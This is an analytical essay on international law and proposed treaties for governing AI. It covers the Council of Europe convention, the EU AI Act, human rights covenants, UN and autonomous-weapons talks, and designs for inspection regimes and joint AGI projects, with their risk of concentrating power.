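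The most dangerous uses of AI can fall outside these rules. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic processes, but the convention creates no court that could reject a state's view of what counts as national security. A government could therefore call protest organisers a security threat and exempt the software it uses to profile them. The convention also excludes national defence entirely.

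The parties are also responsible for enforcement. Each party sets up its own oversight body, which is supposed to be independent. Each party also reports to a conference of the parties within two years. States settle disputes by negotiation and can leave with about three months' notice. They must "assess the need" for a ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, but can decide that none is needed.

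Twenty states and the EU had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel, but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention enters into force at least three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from members of the Council of Europe, so it could not enter into force before February 2027.

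### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is much stronger because it is ordinary law in 27 countries, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that ignore its orders. In 2021, the court fined Poland €1 million a day for ignoring an order about its judges, and the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funding.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. It forbids social scoring, predicting solely from a person's profile that they will commit a crime, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except to find victims and missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or other imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in serious crimes. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. They may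 use face recognition on recorded video under looser conditions, which are part of the act's rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company runs it. The word "exclusively" means that a system an intelligence agency shares with ordinary police is covered when the police use it. A government that wants to avoid the rules therefore has a reason to give the work to its intelligence service.

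Hungary tested the AI Act's bans almost at once. In March 2025 its parliament allowed the authorities to prohibit Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Rights groups argued that this broke the act. Whether it did depends on how quickly a match must come back to count as "real time", because the police send pictures to a forensic institute for matching. A huge crowd marched in Budapest that June anyway, and its size protected the participants. The police said they would not punish them, and no court had yet decided what the act meant.

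### The human rights covenants

The two main UN human rights treaties date from 1966 and have no general exemption for security or defence. More than 170 states are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and the right to vote. Governments can restrict assembly by law where this is necessary for national security or public order, and can suspend many rights in an emergency "which threatens the life of the nation". They may never suspend the right to life or the ban on torture.

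China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but declared that people cannot rely on it directly in American courts. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers rights including work, education and social security. These rights would matter most if states stopped needing their citizens' labour, but the covenant requires each state only to make progress towards them within its available resources. China is a party to this second covenant, but the United States is not.

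| State use of AI | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act | Civil and political covenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software assesses welfare claims | Covered | Covered as high-risk | Covered: no discrimination |
| Police search for protesters' faces | Covered, unless the state invokes national security | Live searches mostly banned, later ones allowed | Covered, but the law may restrict privacy and assembly |
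| An intelligence agency profiles dissidents | The state may exempt it | Outside, if only for national security | Covered, with the same restrictions |
| Army robots fire on a crowd | Probably outside, as national defence | Outside, if only military | Covered by the right to life, even in an emergency |

The covenant covers every row in the table but has the weakest enforcement. The UN committee that monitors it can hear individual complaints only against states that have agreed to this, and the United States, Britain and China have not. The committee's conclusions are not legally binding.

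The European Court of Human Rights issues binding judgments, but its power over a determined government is limited too. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist through the Moscow metro. Police found him in social media posts and seem to have used face recognition to catch him in the metro a few days later. The court ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. By then Russia had been expelled from the Council of Europe over its invasion of Ukraine, had left the court's jurisdiction, and had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

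### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research each year without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its main product is a summary by its co-chairs. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make rules.

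The United States has opposed even this. A White House adviser told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The division has since widened. In November 2026, a draft affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI passed in committee with only 79 votes (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

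The military votes below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Major powers that objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | US and Russia; China abstained |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | US and Russia |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | US, Russia, Britain and France |
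| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | US |
| UN role in AI governance, November 2026 (committee) | 79 | 57 | 47 | US and the EU |

The United States had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. It now feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, although the new resolution did little more than arrange three days of talks. The nuclear resolution called for human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, including the United States, Britain and France, which had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control and may well still do so.

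### Talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked progress towards binding rules at the 2021 review conference. A group of government experts later received a mandate to draft a "set of elements of an instrument" by 2026.

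The group finished in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries accepted the group's text, which defines these weapons, as a first step towards treaty talks. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states that wanted to begin negotiations. The next review conference, in Geneva that November, was to decide whether to begin them.

Russia held up the opening day of talks on autonomous weapons with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting through the week. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he writes that most states initially supported negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold,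 by Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could explain, and later just "an instrument". At about two on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions. Russia objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. About 100 of them had wanted binding rules, but the agreement leaves the instrument's legal status open. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement". It did achieve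 more than the 2021 conference, but Russia and the United States can still veto whatever the next two years of talks produce.

Even a strong protocol might not protect people from their own government. Since 2001 the weapons convention has covered civil wars as well as wars between states, but it excludes riots and other "internal disturbances". Unless the protocol had a wider scope, a government could comply with it abroad and still use autonomous weapons against a crowd in its own capital. Human rights law would then be the main legal restraint. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that this law applies to such weapons.

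### Do human rights treaties reduce repression?

In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway published the first large test of whether human rights treaties change how states behave. She compared 166 countries over almost four decades in five areas, including torture, fair trials and genocide. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally behaved no better than similar countries that had not, and sometimes worse. She suggested that governments earn praise for ratifying, which can relieve the pressure on them to change.

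Governments that ratify differ from those that don't, which is a problem for her comparison. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons tried to correct for this by using influences on ratification that should not affect repression directly, such as a country's legal tradition and how hard its constitution makes ratification. She found that treaties improved some practices, including torture, mainly in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy. Stable democracies had less to improve, and in stable dictatorships nobody could make the government comply.

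In 2014 Christopher Fariss questioned the data used to measure repression, which usually come from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Both organizations now look harder for abuse, and count more kinds of it, than they used to. Suppose a country has 1,000 torture victims in 1985, and monitors learn of one in five. In 2005 it has 500, and monitors learn of two in five. They record 200 victims both times, so a treaty the country ratified in between seems to have had no effect. Fariss allowed for changes in the standard behind the ratings from year to year, and made the years comparable by using records of mass killings, which depend less on that standard. Repression then appeared to have fallen since the 1980s, and countries that had ratified the torture convention did better rather than worse than those that had not.

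David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the improvement comes largely from the records of mass killings. Governments now massacre people less often, but that doesn't prove they torture fewer people. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues pooled 224 studies of treaties in many fields and concluded that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help, and human rights treaties have little of it.

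The evidence is consistent with ratification having a modest effect that varies by country. Hathaway's result is the least reliable of these findings because her method could mistake better monitoring for worse behaviour. Fariss's correction addresses that problem but does not show that ratification caused the improvement. Simmons comes closest to identifying a cause, and in her account the treaty works only through people inside the country.

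### Courts and movements

A treaty gives judges a rule to apply, and campaigners can quote it as a promise the state has made. Simmons argues that people will use a treaty to press for a right if they value the right enough and have a reasonable chance of winning. In an invented example, a group values a court victory over police surveillance at 100 and puts the fees and personal risk of suing at 10. With a 5 per cent chance of winning, its expected gain is only 5, so it does not sue. A treaty that judges take seriously raises the chance to 15 per cent and the expected gain to 15, so the group sues. In a dictatorship with obedient judges, the same treaty might raise the chance only from zero to 1 per cent, and nobody would sue.

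AI could make the first country more like the second, and treaties would then lose their effect there even if the government never withdrew from them. If the police can identify the group's members and harass them, the burden of suing might rise from 10 to 20, and the treaty would no longer change whether they sue. A government whose software and machines carry out its orders can also ignore a judgment more easily, because it needs fewer officials who might insist on obeying the court.

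Courts also need evidence. Yonatan Lupu found in 2013 that joining the civil and political covenant improved respect for free speech, assembly and religion, but not protection from torture and killing. He attributes the difference to evidence, since newspaper bans are public whereas torturers hide what they do. AI surveillance is more like torture in this respect, because people rarely learn that software has put them on a list. The Council of Europe's convention could help by requiring governments to document systems that may significantly affect human rights and to give the records to authorised bodies. But its national security exemption would let governments withhold the records where a court would most need them.

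### Export controls on surveillance technology

Export controls cover what a government's companies sell abroad, not what the government does at home. The main international list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states, including the United States and Russia, coordinate controls on arms and on goods with civilian and military uses. China and Israel, two of the largest sellers of surveillance technology, are not members. The list includes phone interception equipment, systems for monitoring internet traffic and the software that delivers spyware, but not ordinary face recognition. Changes to the list require consensus, so Russia can block additions. Each member state also decides for itself which export licences to grant.

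The EU went further in 2021. A European company now needs a licence to export surveillance technology that isn't on the list if it knows, or officials warn it, that the buyer may use the technology for internal repression. This rule covers only products designed for "covert" surveillance, which may not include visible street cameras. The AI Act bans selling and using certain systems in the EU, but not exporting them.

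The United States has mainly blacklisted companies. In 2019 it restricted American exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese firms over the repression in Xinjiang, and in 2021 it did the same to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. These measures limit what the companies can buy but don't restrict whom they can sell to.

There is little evidence that these measures have reduced repression, and a government that cannot buy surveillance technology from Europe can usually buy it from China. Enforcement can ruin a single firm. The German spyware maker FinFisher went out of business in 2022 while prosecutors were investigating unlicensed sales to Turkey, and NSO had serious financial trouble after it was added to the US Entity List. But Hikvision, which is also on the list, increased its revenue from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to more than 90 billion in 2024, helped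 by a huge home market.

Controls on components may be more effective because fewer countries can make them. American chip restrictions are a likely but unproven cause of the shortage that held back Geedge's researchers. Such restrictions can slow a foreign police state, but the government that imposes them can still use the same chips on its own citizens.

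## Proposed international controls and the risk of a world authority

A stronger treaty on AI could aim to stop anyone from building AI that is dangerous in itself, for example because nobody can control it, or to stop any one state from gaining too much power through AI. A treaty can achieve either aim without the other, though proposals often treat them as one. If ten rival states all ran the same uncontrollable model, none would dominate the rest, but everyone would be in danger. Conversely, if every country stopped at the models it had in December 2026, a government could still use those models to read its citizens' messages.

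*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board to oversee a single government-led project, but explicitly leaves the resulting concentration of power outside its scope. Its only suggestion for reducing that concentration is to confine the board to technical safety. This would limit the board's power, but not the power of whoever runs the project.

Governments have agreed to little that would serve either aim. In September 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents, but it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November they also agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve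 humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

### Four designs

Researchers and politicians have proposed four main kinds of stronger control:

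| Design | Who decides | Who can veto | Who holds the systems | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the atomic energy agency | A board of 35 states | The Security Council's five permanent members, over penalties | Each state | The board reports it, and sanctions may follow |
| Cap on computing power | The US and China | Either of them | Their owners, in monitored buildings | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack |
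| Joint project | Nine founders and later investors, with 52 per cent of votes for the US | The US, or any four founders, on major decisions | The project, in several countries | Founders can switch off its data centres; outsiders lose AI trade |
| National bans on superintelligence | Each legislature | Nobody abroad | Each state keeps its current models | Courts punish companies, but a state can repeal its ban |

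The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for an inspectorate. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it to check that none is missing. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and the same five can veto penalties in the Security Council. An AI inspectorate built this way would restrain the countries that are behind in AI but not the leaders. When OpenAI's leaders proposed such an agency for superintelligence in 2023, they wanted it to concentrate on threats to humanity's survival and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. The agency would not have restricted a government's use of AI on its own people.

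A cap on computing power would bind the leaders too. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a registered building.

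Sixteen of these chips can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the cap. But better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under three months. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms and chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise argues that if states control only computing power, AI will keep improving through better data and algorithms.

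An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty. Either could veto the technical staff's decisions. Both would have to consent to the inspection of a suspicious site, so each could block an inspection of itself, although it would still have foreign monitors at its registered buildings. Each country would be the main restraint on the other. The draft lets a member sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence.

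Scher and colleagues' treaty would also ban superintelligence until researchers can make it safe. Politicians introduced bills for national bans in the US Congress and the British Parliament in September 2026. A national ban does little to stop development in other countries, and Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

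A worldwide ban that every state obeyed would prevent the most extreme concentration of power, in which one state gains a decisive lead over all the others. But someone has to decide when to lift the ban, and under the draft treaty, the United States and China could amend the text without any other country's consent. The two could then agree to jointly build the AI that every other country had given up.

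The fullest plan for a joint project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban all other frontier training in their countries. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

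Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares, but these would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds. The text of the draft treaty leaves out the condition about founders, so under that text the United States might be able to make every decision alone.

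### What inspectors can count

Chips are the easiest part of AI to monitor. Only a few factories can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes thousands. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, roughly what 60,000 American homes use, so it is hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that both sides of an agreement monitor everything that enters or leaves the data centres, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants. It estimates that this will be feasible within two years, mostly using the fences and cameras that data centres already have.

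Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two tasks, checking that declared computing is what the state claims and checking that the state has no undeclared computing. It describes six largely independent methods. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. A state could probably get around the hardware methods until engineers have developed them much further. The other three need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on whether insiders will talk.

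Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence. They argue that inspection has worked best when the forbidden activity looks different from civilian work and is not integrated into the economy, and that a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions. A government's domestic use of AI meets neither condition. For example, a government may use the same model to profile dissidents and to answer letters about parking fines.

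Domestic repression also needs far less computing power than training. Suppose the police want an AI to read the files of the 500,000 people flagged in the earlier surveillance example, at 100,000 tokens per file. They use a free model that applies 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to each token. At about two operations per parameter, the job takes 3 × 10²¹ operations, which sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would finish in less than six days. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the police would not even have to register the chips.

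Registering the chips would also reveal little about how they are used, so a police state's data centre could pass every inspection. The draft lets owners keep running existing models and allows less intrusive monitoring of intelligence agencies and armed forces. Verification methods also try to keep data confidential, since no state would accept inspectors who could copy its secrets.

This gap is more serious for the concentration of power than the risk of a hidden training run. A government that wants to profile protesters or automate its ministries can do much of it with models that already exist. Outsiders usually learn about such uses from leaks, procurement records and people who flee. Scher and colleagues' draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, but only if they report breaches of the treaty or activities that seriously risk human extinction. It would be easy to extend that offer to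 a police analyst with evidence of political profiling.

### An agreement between two powers

Suppose two rival countries, Norland and Esteria, each own a million H100 chips. They agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, that three officials must approve any large operation by armed robots, and that neither will use AI to profile citizens by their political opinions.

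One chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run that reached the limit would take 2.9 million chip-days. Norland could complete it in about five months with 20,000 hidden chips, 2 per cent of the number it declares. Esteria's count therefore has to be accurate to within 2 per cent to detect them, and inspectors who came twice a year might arrive after the run was over. The hidden chips would use about 14 megawatts, against 700 for the declared ones, so an estimate of total power use that could be wrong by 5 per cent would not reveal them.

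| What Esteria needs to know | What it can observe | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips Norland has | Factory output, imports, serial numbers | 20,000 smuggled chips |
| What the declared chips are doing | Power use, traffic between chips, logs | A forbidden run disguised as permitted work |
| Whether scientists are finding ways to train with less computing power | Interviews, job changes, informers | A small team working in secret |
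| Whether three officials control the robots | A demonstration during an inspection | A software update the next day |
| Whether the police profile dissidents | Very little, unless somebody talks | The whole programme |

Norland needs to know the same things about Esteria. Both would willingly pay to check the first three, because a secret model could threaten them. But if Norland profiles its own dissidents, Esteria loses nothing. Esteria might not complain, since Norland could then ask about Esteria's police. If both rulers wanted to profile dissidents, their negotiators would probably drop the clause on profiling before signing. The treaty would then protect the two governments from each other, but it would not protect their citizens from either government.

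### Why states refuse or accept inspection

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium mines. It would inspect every country, and no state could veto punishing a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working.

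The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while the Americans kept their weapons. It would then have had to trust an authority in which American allies had most of the votes. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

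China would have a similar objection to Forethought's joint project. China could apply to join, but it would have to stop training its own frontier models while a project with an American majority continued. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by giving China an equal veto, but this means their council could not find China in breach unless China agreed.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites without an international authority above them. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two countries agreed to inspections only at listed sites. The United States had dropped its own demand to inspect anywhere at any time, partly because it didn't want Soviet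 inspectors in its most secret facilities.

Two features of that treaty would be hard to repeat with AI. A missile is large and leaves the factory through a gate, while a model is a file that an engineer can copy. Each side also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have let the other side win a war. If a single secret AI project could produce a decisive lead, a state would want much more certainty that its rivals had stopped before it stopped its own. Even with these advantages, the missile treaty did not last, and the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

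### A single authority over every state

An authority that could make the United States and China obey would need more force than either country, or control over something both depend on, such as chips. It might then be the most powerful organisation in the world, with nobody able to make it obey.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent internal or external threats to its supremacy. The agency could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI system. Bostrom thinks that a good singleton could solve problems that need every country to cooperate, such as arms races, and could confine itself to enforcing a few agreed rules. But a bad singleton could last forever if nobody can overthrow it.

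A joint AGI project might become a world authority without anybody planning it, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might soon be able to disarm other countries and stop them from building their own. The board could give power back, but only if it wanted to. This scenario would require very fast, sustained progress that didn't depend on outsiders, and Forethought doesn't claim to know how likely that is.

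Forethought concludes that the first project should belong to several democracies, because the others could oppose a member that became authoritarian. It thinks including every country would add much less. It calculates that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people multiplies the number of people represented by at least a hundred million, while extending the project to all eight billion adds only about another factor of ten. This is a good argument against dictatorship but a weak one for leaving most countries out, because a Nigerian would have hardly more say over a project run by nine rich democracies than over one run by the United States.

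Immanuel Kant considered a world state in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) and preferred a federation of free republics. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Caplan also fears a world government, but he worries that it might not collapse, because no freer country would be left for comparison. AI makes Caplan's version more plausible because it could help a ruler monitor distant provinces, which Kant's despot would have had to govern through officials he could not watch.

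### States that bind one another

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that countries can avoid both anarchy and a world ruler by restraining one another through institutions that deny any country or central body the means to dominate. His main example is the United States between the Constitution of 1787 and the Civil War. The American states could not make war on one another, but they kept their own militias, and the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers in 1860. Deudney sees nuclear arms control as another way for countries to bind themselves.

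The arrangement in his example collapsed into a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and the federal government emerged much stronger. While the arrangement lasted, it left each state free to enslave people. Norland and Esteria's treaty would have the same defect, since governments that restrain one another may also agree to ignore what each does at home.

Mutual restraint also depends on each state having something the others need. The Netherlands could refuse to sell its chipmaking machines to an American project that broke its promises, and Forethought lists such threats among the reasons the United States might agree to share control. But the threat would no longer work once the project had enough chips or could make its own machines. Other founders would therefore have to secure their rights before the project succeeded.

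Deudney's approach is the better answer to the dilemma for now. The missile treaty shows that rivals can inspect each other without creating an authority over both, and either country could leave without losing its independence. Mutual inspection works less well with many parties, because every state would need to inspect every other or trust someone to do it.

### Divided keys, deadlines, exit and access

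Forethought's plan would divide control of the AI itself by encrypting the model and giving each founder a part, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it. This would stop one government from taking a stored copy for itself, but the project must decrypt the model to run it. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, whose soldiers could seize them while the model was running.

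The plan guards against this with switches that the other founders could use to shut the data centres down. The switches would themselves be dangerous if any one founder could use them alone. Suppose each of the nine has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of using its switch by mistake, under pressure or because of a hack. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would then be about 17 per cent a year. Requiring two founders to act together would cut it to about 1.3 per cent, and no single government could block a justified shutdown. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through verification equipment, since the equipment could itself centralise power.

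Expiry dates have a good precedent in Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes as a model. Under its interim agreement of 1964, an American company held about 61 per cent of the votes. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent, and the United States gave up its majority. But communications satellites could never have enabled it to disarm the other members. Forethought's draft would allow the interim arrangement to last for up to five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that comes first. If a project could become a world government as fast as Forethought says it might, five years could be far too late. An earlier deadline, after which the project would have to stop unless the members renewed it, would give the weaker members more bargaining power.

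A right to leave checks an authority only if a country can leave safely. Scher and colleagues let members withdraw with a year's notice, but a departing state must first give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable, and other countries may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. The terms are strict for a reason, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But if leaving weakens a country without making it freer, the threat to leave will not restrain the council. One compromise would let a country reject new rules while staying bound by the original limits on training.

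Shared access helps most with the second aim. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries. If courts, newspapers and opposition parties can use models as good as the government's, they are more likely to notice and challenge what it is doing. However, each additional user might misuse a dangerous model. Controls on computing power can work against the second aim, because collecting chips in a few buildings makes them easier to count but also easier for the local government to seize.

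Letting people use the strongest models through a monitored service, without giving them the model files, would reduce the risk of misuse. It would also let the operator read users' questions and cut off their access. An opposition party would need a legal right to keep using the service, and the operator would need to be somewhere the party's government could not reach.
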